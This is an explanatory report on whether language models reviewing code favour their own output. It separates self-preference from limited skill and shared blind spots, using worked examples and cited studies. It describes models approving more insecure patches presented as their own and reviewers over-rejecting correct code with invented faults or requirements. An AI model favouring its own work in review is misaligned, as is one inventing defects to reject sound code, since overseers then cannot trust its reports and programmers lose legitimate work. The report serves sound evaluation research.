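# Self-Preference and Capability in Code Review by Language Models

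## How language models review code, and what counts as reviewing one's own

In code review, programmers read one another's changes to a program before the changes are merged into the main version. The aim is to catch defects early, but review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps: choosing which changes deserve attention, gathering the background to a change, judging the change, and sending it back for revision until it is fit to merge.

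Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the code and do much of the reviewing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a team of Claude agents review nearly every pull request (a proposed code change, posted for discussion before merging). According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), 54% of its pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16%. OpenAI's Codex system reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside ones a day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe Codex's code generator and code reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks".

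In this report, the writer is the model or person that produced the code, and the reviewer is the model that judges it. In human code review, the two are normally different people. When one model does both jobs, it may miss bugs that another reader would catch, and this could happen for more than one reason.

### What a review looks like

In the simplest kind of review, the reviewer reads a program and a description of what it should do, then gives a verdict of right or wrong.

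Commercial tools tend to return a list of defects instead. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the Claude tool attaches each finding to a line of code, tags it by severity, and neither approves nor blocks the change. Researchers who want a verdict from such a tool have to make up their own rule for turning findings into a yes or a no. The version of the Claude tool that programmers run on their own machines can also apply its findings to the code if given an extra flag, in which case the review produces a rewritten program.

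Researchers who study favouritism often use another form of review, in which the reviewer chooses between two programs, because one of the two can be its own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) gives the same pairs to a neutral judge, a third model that wrote neither program, and uses its choices as a baseline. The drawback of a forced choice is that it records only which program the reviewer prefers, and both may be wrong.

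How a model is asked to review code affects the accuracy of its verdicts. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 small programming tasks. They asked for the verdict in three ways: a bare yes or no, a yes or no with a short explanation, and a yes or no with an explanation and a repaired program if the answer was no. Asking for the extra work made the verdicts worse, which Jin and Chen attribute to excessive fault-finding in correct code. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its programming tool, similarly warn that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Error rates from a study that asked only for verdicts are therefore not directly comparable with those from a study that also asked for repairs.

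The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer can see and do. Many earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff (the lines that changed) and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 reviewer the whole repository (all of a project's files) and let it run code, and it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Jin and Chen's reviewers had only a plain-language specification and one function, with no tests.

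### One buggy function

Here is a short Python function with a mistake in it.

```python
def longest_run(xs):
    """Return the length of the longest run of equal neighbours in xs."""
    best = 0
    run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == xs[i - 1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

The specification is the sentence in quotation marks. The loop records a run only when a different element ends it, so it misses a run that reaches the end of the list. The function correctly returns 2 for `[3, 3, 1]`, but it returns 1 for `[1, 2, 2]`, when the answer should be 2.

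Experimenters can check whether a program is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. Collections of programming tasks come with tests, which are inputs paired with their expected outputs, and experimenters can hide these tests from both the writer and the reviewer. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The program here counts as wrong because it fails on `[1, 2, 2]`.

A reviewer that passes `longest_run` as it stands makes a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the reviewer passes. A false alarm is the rejection of correct code, such as when a reviewer rejects a properly repaired version of the function and wrongly claims that it crashes on an empty list. Each rate means little without the other, since a reviewer that rejects everything never accepts a bug. Published names for these errors conflict. Jin and Chen call an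 accepted bug a "false positive", a phrase that people who build bug detectors generally use for a false alarm.

The usual measure for a list of defects is recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. `longest_run` has one defect, so recall on it is either 0% or 100%. Across 100 functions with one defect each, a reviewer that reports 60 of the defects has a recall of 60%. Recall is paired with precision, the share of reported defects that are real. A reviewer that reports both the missing last run and the imaginary crash in `longest_run` has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

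Designers trade precision and recall against each other. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall so that programmers would trust the comments they received. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested reviewing over several rounds of revision, found that Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported problems so conservatively that their recall was consistently low. Low recall can therefore result from a strict threshold for reporting bugs as well as from a failure to detect them.

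A model's solve rate on a task measures how hard it is for the model to write a correct program, and doesn't involve reviewing. For example, if a model writes `longest_run` in twenty separate conversations and fifteen of the programs pass the hidden tests, its solve rate on that task is 75%.

Hidden tests can also score a rewritten program. A reviewer can find a bug and explain it correctly but still return a wrong program. For example, a plausible fix for `longest_run` changes the last line to `return max(best, run)`. This fixes the result for `[1, 2, 2]` but makes the function return 1 instead of 0 for an empty list.

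The tests catch a bug only if one of their inputs triggers it. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that some wrong programs pass the tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems. If the tests for `longest_run` included no list whose longest run comes last, the function would count as correct, and a reviewer who spotted the bug would be recorded as raising a false alarm.

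### What makes code the reviewer's own

Studies use "own code" for several different situations, and a result about one need not hold for another.

The narrowest sense of reviewing one's own code is review inside the conversation that produced it. The reviewer's context still contains the plan, the reasoning, and very likely its own statement that the work is finished. Claude Code's local review ran this way by default until version 2.1.218, when Anthropic moved it to a separate context. The Claude Code best-practices guide says that a fresh context helps because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote", but it cites no measurement.

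When a model reviews its own code in a fresh session, it no longer has the conversation in which it wrote the code. It receives the code as it would anyone else's, but the same training shaped both the writing and the review. Same-model review includes reviews in either the original session or a fresh one. In cross-model review, one model writes the code and a different model reviews it.

Different models may still be related, such as two sizes or two versions from one company. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge text, counts a judge's preference for a related model as a kind of self-preference. It measures how much more a judge favours the related model's answers than human labels do, then subtracts the same excess in six control judges. Most of the differences were positive. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes another experiment in which judges never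 scored their own output, yet favoured output from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Finally, an experimenter can take any patch (a small change to existing code) and present it as the reviewer's own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which covers ten models, reports that models rated patches presented this way as more correct and less risky. They also approved more insecure patches, with the largest increase when the patch appeared in an earlier turn of the same conversation. However, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that models in the conversation where they had written a draft were not detectably more reluctant to accept a fix verified by a program than fresh models that had never seen the drafting. Those drafts were answers to written instructions, so the result may not carry over to code.

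### Three explanations for a missed bug

Suppose a model wrote `longest_run`, and in a fresh session the same model passes it.

The model may lack the skill to follow a loop reliably to its last step, in which case it will miss this bug no matter who wrote the function.

Or the model may have a shared blind spot, a gap in knowledge or attention that leads it both to write a bug and to miss it in review. It could be a capable reviewer but never consider what happens to a run when the list ends. Letting it execute code would not necessarily help, because it would still have to think of trying a list like `[1, 2, 2]`. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found a pattern of this kind in automatic test writing. When a model wrote tests after faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault and caught significantly fewer bugs than tests generated independently.

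The remaining possibility is self-preference, meaning that the reviewer treats the code more favourably because it is, or seems to be, its own. In that case, the model is capable of finding the bug and would have found it if the identical function had come from somewhere else.

A count of missed bugs cannot show whether the cause is limited skill, a blind spot shared with the writer, or self-preference. Even an impartial reviewer can miss more bugs in its own code than in other models' code, because its own bugs are concentrated in the tasks it finds hard. The remedy depends on the cause. If the reviewer lacks skill, the team needs a stronger one, whether or not it is related to the writer. If the reviewer shares the writer's blind spot, the team needs one without that blind spot, which could be weaker overall. If the problem is self-preference, hiding who wrote the code may be enough. A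 team that misjudges the cause can spend money on a different model when it needs a stronger one, or remove signs of authorship from code that the reviewer lacks the skill to understand.

None of the remedies is sure to work. A different model used as the reviewer will sometimes miss the same bugs as the first, because models' mistakes overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between accurate models, even after accounting for shared origins. The overlap affected judging too, because a model that checks answers against its own will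 accept a wrong answer that it shares. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grew more similar as capability rose. For code, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) collected programs from 23 models in three programming languages and found that the failures clustered in a few families of bugs that recurred across the programs.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words of an answer with synonyms to obscure its authorship. Self-preference returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the two answers being compared.

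### Where the worry came from

By 2023, researchers had noticed that models favoured their own answers in chat benchmarks. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked whether a model prefers a text *because* it wrote the text, and much of the current concern about self-review stems from their answer.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw two summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In one task it said which summary it preferred, and in the other which it had written. Models tend to favour an option because of its position (Llama 2 switched to the other summary 89% of the time when the order was reversed), so each model saw every pair in both orders. The score is the model's average confidence in its own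 summary, so 0.5 means indifference.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Its self-preference score was 0.71 on XSum and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Human annotators also preferred its summaries, by 57% to 43% over GPT-3.5's and 63% to 37% over Llama 2's, but these margins were smaller than those in GPT-4's own choices.

The central experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples to recognise their own summaries. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. For GPT-3.5 on XSum, recognition went from 0.54 to 0.90 and preference from 0.58 to 0.90. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. But a model could also be answering both questions from the same cue, such as length, in which case the two scores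 would rise together without either causing the other. Their label test is more direct, but its results are mixed. Swapping the name labels on the XSum summaries lowered GPT-4's preference for its own from 0.73 to 0.32. On CNN/DailyMail the swap barely changed GPT-4's preference, and the labels made no difference to Llama 2 on either dataset.

The study has further limits as evidence about code review. It tested prose, and later tests on programs, including those in *Style, Not Self*, trace much of the apparent self-recognition to surface features that can be removed. Summaries also have no hidden tests to check their quality. A model is justified in preferring its own work when that work is better, and Panickssery and colleagues list the lack of control for true quality as a limitation. They can show that two models' preferences for themselves sum to more than 1, so on some articles each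 model must prefer its own summary to the other's, and they cannot both be right. The models are also several generations old, and the effect varied among them. Before any extra training, Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both recognition and preference, where chance is 0.5.

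## Why missing more bugs in one's own code need not be self-preference

Suppose a model catches 44% of the bugs in its own code and 60% of the bugs in another model's code. This 16-point gap need not be favouritism, because the two sets of bugs come from different problems, and the gap can appear even if the model doesn't know who wrote the code it is reviewing.

### A model's bugs come from the problems it finds hard

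In a made-up example with 100 programming tasks, model A can solve half of them fairly reliably and mostly fails on the other half. It writes 5 buggy programs on the first half and 45 on the second, so 90% of its buggy programs are for tasks it mostly fails. Model B, which has different strengths, writes 15 buggy programs on each half.

Now A reviews all the buggy programs. It catches 80% of the bugs in programs for problems it can solve and 40% of the rest, whoever wrote the code.

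- A's own bugs: 0.90 × 40% + 0.10 × 80% = 44%
- B's bugs: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 80% = 60%

The gap is the product of two differences. The first is in A's catch rate, which is 40 points higher on tasks it can solve than on tasks it can't. The second is in the share of bugs that come from tasks A can't solve, which is 90% for its own bugs and 50% for the other model's. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. There is also no gap within each group of tasks, since A catches 80% of both models' bugs on the tasks it can solve and 40% of both on the rest.

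*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reasoning to forced choices. Earlier studies had counted a model as showing harmful self-preference when it chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. But the model had answered all of those questions wrong, so it was probably a poor judge of them anyway. Roytburg and colleagues replaced its wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer and asked it to choose again. If the model chooses the third model's wrong answer about as often as it chose its own, authorship explains little of its original choice.

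They reran four earlier studies this way, including the summarisation experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had given its own wrong programs a 38.7% chance of being the better answer, only 9 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong programs. For Qwen2.5 32B, the excess was half a point. Seven of the eleven models still had a statistically significant excess on code, the largest being about 10 points.

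That remainder is an upper estimate of favouritism on these tasks because, as Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge, the two wrong answers may be wrong for different reasons. A model's own wrong program contains a mistake that the model is prone to, while another model's may contain one that it would detect.

### When a strong writer's bugs are hard for everyone

The bugs can also differ. A strong model makes few plain mistakes, so most bugs in its code are subtle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of a strong model's bugs are subtle, compared with 20% of a weak model's. As a reviewer, the strong model catches 90% of plain bugs and 40% of subtle ones. The weak model catches 60% and 20%. Neither model's catch rates depend on who wrote the code.

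| Reviewer | Strong model's bugs caught | Weak model's bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 50% | 80% |
| Weak model | 28% | 52% |

The strong model seems 30 points more lenient on its own code than on its rival's, while the weak model seems 24 points harsher on its own. An experimenter who tested only one of them would wrongly report a bias for or against a model's own code.

There is good evidence for this pattern outside code. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Nearly every checker caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when the writer was stronger. Weak models' wrong solutions often contained contradictions,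 while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. Zhou and colleagues compared writers on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so the drop can't be due entirely to strong and weak models failing on different problems.

In their results, models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers. But the difficulty of a problem mainly affected whether checkers accepted correct answers, and had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. The 80% and 40% in the first example are therefore an assumption that needs testing on code.

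In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. This could be partiality, but it may also arise because some recent models check their work without being asked. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that a second check by the same model then adds little. If the model has already fixed the errors it can detect, only those it can't detect are left for review. None of their tasks involved code, but a model that debugs its code before submitting it would filter its bugs in the same way.

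### The two-by-two table

One remedy is to have both models review both models' code. Here is another invented table, again showing recall.

| Reviewer | Written by A | Written by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 65% | 55% |

A's bugs are harder to find than B's, which is the writer effect. In the top row, A misses far more bugs in its own code than in B's, but B also catches 20 points fewer in A's code than in its own. The reviewer effect is the 10-point difference between the rows, and it means that A is the better reviewer.

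The same-model interaction is whatever the pairing adds once these two effects are gone. Write AB for the recall when A reviews B's code, and so on. Then

interaction = (AA + BB) / 2 − (AB + BA) / 2

Each half of the formula includes each reviewer once and each writer once, so the effects of one model being a better reviewer overall, or writing code that is harder to review, cancel out. In the table above, the interaction is (50 + 60) / 2 − (70 + 40) / 2 = 0. If both models had caught 6 points fewer of their own bugs, with AA at 44% and BB at 54%, the interaction would be −6 points. Statisticians also report this quantity without dividing it, or divided by four, so published figures may need converting before comparison.

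*Play Favorites* (2025) applies a related method to numerical ratings. It models a judge's rating as the answer's quality multiplied by a factor for how that judge uses the scale, plus a fixed bonus if the judge wrote the answer. The bonus estimates self-bias. This method requires an outside measure of quality, whereas the two-by-two table compares the two reviewers with each other. Larger tables work on the same principle. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which used ten judges, the models that received high scores from all the judges also gave themselves high scores. Average self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed the effect to vary between judges.

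### What the interaction still contains

An interaction of −6 points is better evidence of self-preference than a gap in one row, but it is not a measure of self-preference. If the first example is made symmetrical, so that B also catches 44% of its own bugs and 60% of A's, the two models are equally good reviewers and their bugs are equally hard to find on average. The interaction is 44 − 60 = −16 points, and all of it comes from each model's bugs clustering in the problems it can't solve. The interaction controls for difficulty that both reviewers face, but not for difficulty specific to one model.

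Even the strong and weak models produce a small interaction of (50 + 52) / 2 − (80 + 28) / 2 = −3 points, because the strong reviewer gains more than the weak one when bugs are obvious. Subtracting averages can't fully remove this difference.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing reviews of the same tasks, or of tasks on which the reviewer has a similar solve rate. A shared blind spot, such as forgetting the run at the end of the list in `longest_run`, would remain. If such gaps account for 6 in every 100 of each model's bugs, the interaction is about −6 points, the same as if each model had knowingly left 6 in every 100 of its own bugs unreported. To tell these apart, researchers must change the apparent author without changing the code.

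The interaction can also be too small. If neither A nor B checks the end of the list, recall is low in all four cells and the interaction doesn't change. A result of zero means only that a model's blind spots overlap with its own bugs no more than with the other model's.

### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

Models' errors overlap heavily, at least on multiple-choice questions. The 60% agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found comes from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They left out questions that either model had answered correctly, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give about 13%.

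This overlap can look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key for grading other models, without telling it whose answers it was grading. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

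The 60% figure doesn't carry over to code. It isn't the share of questions on which models fail together, and it depends on there being only three wrong answers to choose from, some of them written to be tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one option was attractive. A program can go wrong in many more ways. A code reviewer is also reading a program rather than writing one, so it may recognise a mistake it would have made itself.

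For code, the closest equivalent is whether two programs fail the same tests. If each fails 4 tests out of 10, independent failures would overlap on 1.6 tests on average (4 × 4 / 10). Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues made this comparison in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), using programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. On ordinary inputs, the overlap was on average about 2 standard deviations above the level expected from independent failures. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, it was 3.4 standard deviations above. Programs by the same model overlapped more than programs by different models, but only by 0.4 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 0.8 on edge cases. Most of the overlap therefore also occurred between programs by different models.

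Part of it may come from the tests, since the calculation treats them all as equally hard to pass. But when Nogueira and colleagues read some of the faulty programs, they found shared causes even where the failures looked different. On one problem about connected regions of a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were laid out.

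This gives some reason to expect shared blind spots in code review. But the study measured writing, and a model that makes a mistake when writing code may still catch it when reading. We can't infer from the overlap in test failures whether a same-model interaction exists or how large it is.

### A reviewer that flags more catches more

All of the tables above use recall, which depends partly on how readily a reviewer complains.

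Signal detection theory separates skill from readiness to complain. It assumes that each program gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a bug, and that the reviewer rejects the program when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

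H is the share of buggy programs that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct programs it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells buggy code from correct code. The threshold, c, is lower for a reviewer that rejects code more readily.

Suppose one reviewer rejects 60% of buggy programs and 11% of correct ones, while another rejects 84% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.5. The 24-point difference in recall comes entirely from their thresholds, which are about 0.5 and −0.25.

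Self-preference could lead a model to demand more evidence before rejecting its own code. It would then catch fewer of its own bugs and raise fewer false alarms on its own correct programs. Checking false alarms therefore helps, but the selection of problems can produce the same pattern without self-preference. A model's correct programs come mostly from problems it can solve, and Zhou and colleagues found that checkers recognise correct answers more reliably on easier problems, so correct programs need to be matched by task, just as buggy ones do.

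Jin and Chen's study of overcorrection shows how far thresholds can move when self-preference is impossible. Their five reviewers judged programs from existing collections, none of which the reviewers had written for the experiment. These are the error rates on MBPP, the largest of the three collections, when the prompt asked for a bare verdict and when it also asked for an explanation and a repair:

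| Reviewer | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | Buggy code accepted: with repair | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | about 0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 7.7% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 1.9% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3% | 4.3% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

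With the bare verdict, Llama 3.1 8B rejected more of the buggy programs than any other model, but it also rejected three quarters of the correct ones. Ranking the five models by recall alone would make it the best reviewer.

The longer prompt made every model on this collection reject more correct and incorrect code. For GPT-4o, it removed 19 false acceptances and added 267 false alarms. Applying the formulas to the table's figures gives almost the same sensitivity under both prompts for Claude (about 1.3) and Gemini (about 1.7), so the prompt mainly moved their thresholds. Llama's sensitivity fell from about 1.1 to 0.9 and Mistral's from 1.3 to 1.1. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, however, asking Mistral for an explanation without a repair made it more lenient.

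A reviewer can also correctly reject a program without identifying its bug. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the reviewers' explanations with the known bugs. When the models correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, they named the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time. Recall measured from verdicts alone therefore includes some rejections in which the reviewer objected to something else. Among the explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% claimed a general logic error, often with no input that would show it, and 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

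Running the code removed many of these false alarms. When a model rejected a program and offered a repair, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the repair added nothing or broke something. The average false alarm rate on MBPP fell from 69% to 29%, while the models accepted slightly more bugs. Some of the original rejections may have been reasonable, because a one-sentence specification can permit behaviour that differs from the collection's reference solution. The rates also come from short functions and from models that have since been replaced.

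## Do models find more bugs in problems they can solve?

The first worked example assumed that a model catches more bugs in programs for tasks it can solve. If real reviewers catch the same share of bugs whether or not they can solve the task, the clustering of a model's bugs in its hardest tasks doesn't affect recall, and a gap in recall between its own code and other code needs another explanation.

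The most direct test on code found that models were hardly any better at reviewing a program when they could have written a correct one themselves, although it seems obvious that they should be. However, the test used models from 2023, and its design may have hidden a relationship.

### A test with subtly wrong programs

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled programs from three families of open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) and kept the incorrect ones that could look correct at a glance. For HumanEval, an incorrect program had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests. For LeetCode, a collection of job-interview problems, it had to finish without crashing or running out of time. For ODEX, which tests knowledge of Python libraries, it only had to be short and free of syntax errors.

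Each problem then contributed five correct and five wrong programs by the same writer, so a reviewer that guessed would score 50%. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60% on HumanEval and ODEX, and most of their errors were false acceptances. GPT-4 scored about 80% and didn't lean towards acceptance.

Gu and colleagues sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard according to the reviewer's solve rate. The reviewers' accuracy was about the same in all three groups and, across individual problems, nearly uncorrelated with solve rate. Reviewers did no worse on their own wrong programs than on other models'. Wrong programs from strong models were no harder to judge than those from weak models, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' wrong mathematical solutions were harder to judge.

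These results are consistent, since equal catch rates should leave no gap on a model's own code. But the design also removed most of the clustering by including five wrong programs per problem, regardless of how often the writer failed on that problem.

The near-zero correlation may also understate the benefit of being able to solve a problem. Gu and colleagues dropped any problem for which the writer hadn't produced enough correct and incorrect programs, which excludes the problems it always or never solved. Most of the reviewers were only 10 points better than guessing, which left little room for their skill to vary between problems. Bugs may also be subtler on problems the model usually solves. When a model solves a problem nine times out of ten, its rare failures are probably edge cases, while many of its failures on a problem it hardly ever solves will be plain misunderstandings. The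 subtler bugs could then cancel the advantage of understanding the problem. There is slight evidence of this for GPT-4, which was more likely to accept a wrong HumanEval program the more tests the program passed. Most of the other models showed no such pattern.

Models no longer all tend to accept the code they review. The newer reviewers in Jin and Chen's study rejected many correct programs. GPT-4's 80% also didn't hold for all code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 was the best judge tested but still often misjudged functions from CoderEval, a set of Java and Python tasks. Some of those functions call code that the judge couldn't see, but this wasn't the main cause, because the results were similar for functions that needed no outside code.

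We don't yet know whether the near-zero correlation holds for current models, because later work on code has mostly measured related abilities, such as repair or test writing. Outside code, *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that a model ranked answers to the same question much more reliably when the answering model usually got that question right. On questions with few correct answers, the right and wrong answers were also harder to tell apart, so the quality of the answers may explain this difference as much as the judge's own understanding does.

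### Better solvers and solvable tasks

People often cite a stronger result here, that models that solve more problems are also better judges. This result compares different models, so it doesn't imply that any one model judges better on the tasks it can solve. The following example uses two invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Solve rate, easy tasks | Solve rate, hard tasks | Recall, easy tasks | Recall, hard tasks |
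|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 95% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Weak model | 60% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The model that is better at solving tasks is also better at reviewing code, but neither model catches more bugs in the tasks it finds easy. This could happen if more training improved both abilities without either depending on the other. A team with these two models would do better to use the stronger one for review, but limiting it to tasks it can solve would not help.

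*JudgeBench* (2024) tested models on choosing between a right and a wrong answer to questions in several subjects. Overall, each model's share of correct choices was close to the share of questions it could solve itself, but in coding every model was better at solving the problems than at choosing between the answers. These results are averages over many questions, so they don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

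In another *JudgeBench* result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer in 64.3% of pairs written by GPT-4o but only 44.8% of pairs it had written itself. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. The two-by-two formula gives an interaction of about −8 points, so the two models did worse on their own pairs after allowing for average skill and difficulty. Self-preference is an unlikely cause because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, so a judge that favoured its own work had no reason to choose one over the other. The more likely cause is that each set contained questions its writer had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Most of the questions were not about code.

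A judge can also identify the stronger model without detecting errors. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), which covered eight models on mathematics problems, judges tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, alone predicted 70% of their choices.

Even a clear correlation between a model's ability to solve tasks and its ability to find bugs in them would not show that one causes the other, because a simple task may be easy both to solve and to review. A better comparison gives the same buggy program to one reviewer that can solve the task and another that can't, then adjusts for how good each reviewer is overall.

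### Solving the problem and comparing answers

If being able to solve a problem helps a model review code for it, one likely reason is that the model can compare the program with its own solution. For `longest_run`, it could write its own version, try both on a few lists, and reject the program if the results differ.

A simple model shows what to expect from this method. Let *s* be the probability that the reviewer's own solution is correct, and *q* the probability that, when its solution is wrong, it has the same bug as the program under review. Let *t* be the probability that the inputs it tries will expose a difference between two programs that behave differently. Then

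recall = t × (1 − (1 − s) × q)

false alarm rate = t × (1 − s)

The reviewer misses a bug if its own solution shares it or if its inputs don't expose it. It raises a false alarm when its own solution is wrong and the inputs reveal the disagreement. With *t* at 90%, the formulas give:

| Reviewer's solve rate | Recall if q = 10% | Recall if q = 50% | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 9% |
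| 20% | 83% | 54% | 72% |

A reviewer that compares a program with its own solution can catch most wrong programs even when it can't solve the task, provided that models' mistakes rarely coincide, because two programs that are wrong in different ways disagree. However, it also flags correct programs, since they disagree with its wrong solution too. Zhou and colleagues found something similar outside code, where difficulty mainly affected whether checkers accepted correct answers. Recall falls steeply only when the reviewer's mistakes match the writer's. If reviewers work this way, their solve rate should matter more for recall in same-model review than in cross-model review.

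How often the mistakes match is therefore important. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared which tests each wrong program passed and failed on 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Most pairs of model-written programs got the same result on at least nine tests in ten (a similarity above 0.8 on the paper's scale). Programs by the same model were even more alike, while human submissions varied much more. The measure doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most programs pass most tests. Nogueira and colleagues corrected for this and found that programs by the same model overlapped only slightly more than programs by different models.

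Zhang and colleagues also ran models' programs on tests the models had written themselves. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed up to 40 percentage points more often than on the official tests. When it supplied only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, its programs passed at most 5 points more often. This suggests that the models were fairly good at choosing inputs but repeated their own mistakes when working out the expected outputs. Models that first wrote an explanation of how to solve the problem produced little better code, and a flawed explanation could make the code worse. Correct explanations written by people helped a good deal more.

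However, *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* reports that tests written by models missed bugs in human-written programs far more often than in model-written ones. If shared mistakes were the main obstacle, one would expect the tests to miss more bugs in model-written programs. Human contestants' mistakes may be harder to anticipate because they are more varied, as they were in Zhang and colleagues' data.

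Inputs that expose subtle bugs can be difficult to choose. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models a problem and an incorrect solution, asked for an input on which the solution fails, and ran code to check the answer. It concludes that finding such an input can be harder for models than solving the problem.

A reviewer that can't run a program must also work out what the program returns, and the intended behaviour can mislead it. Gu and colleagues asked models to predict the output of wrong programs without showing them the specification. The models often gave the output that a correct program would have produced. One function was meant to check whether brackets balance, but its first lines returned `False` for any text containing a closing bracket. GPT-4 identified the closing bracket in `()` but concluded that the check didn't apply because the bracket came after an opening one,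 an exception that isn't in the code.

Some failures occur even when the model interprets the task correctly. GPT-3.5 approved a program that only counted opening and closing brackets, even though, when asked to implement the same specification, it wrote correctly about their order. GPT-4 sometimes identified the bug but dismissed it. For instance, it noted that a program ignored capital consonants, then assumed that the input would be lowercase.

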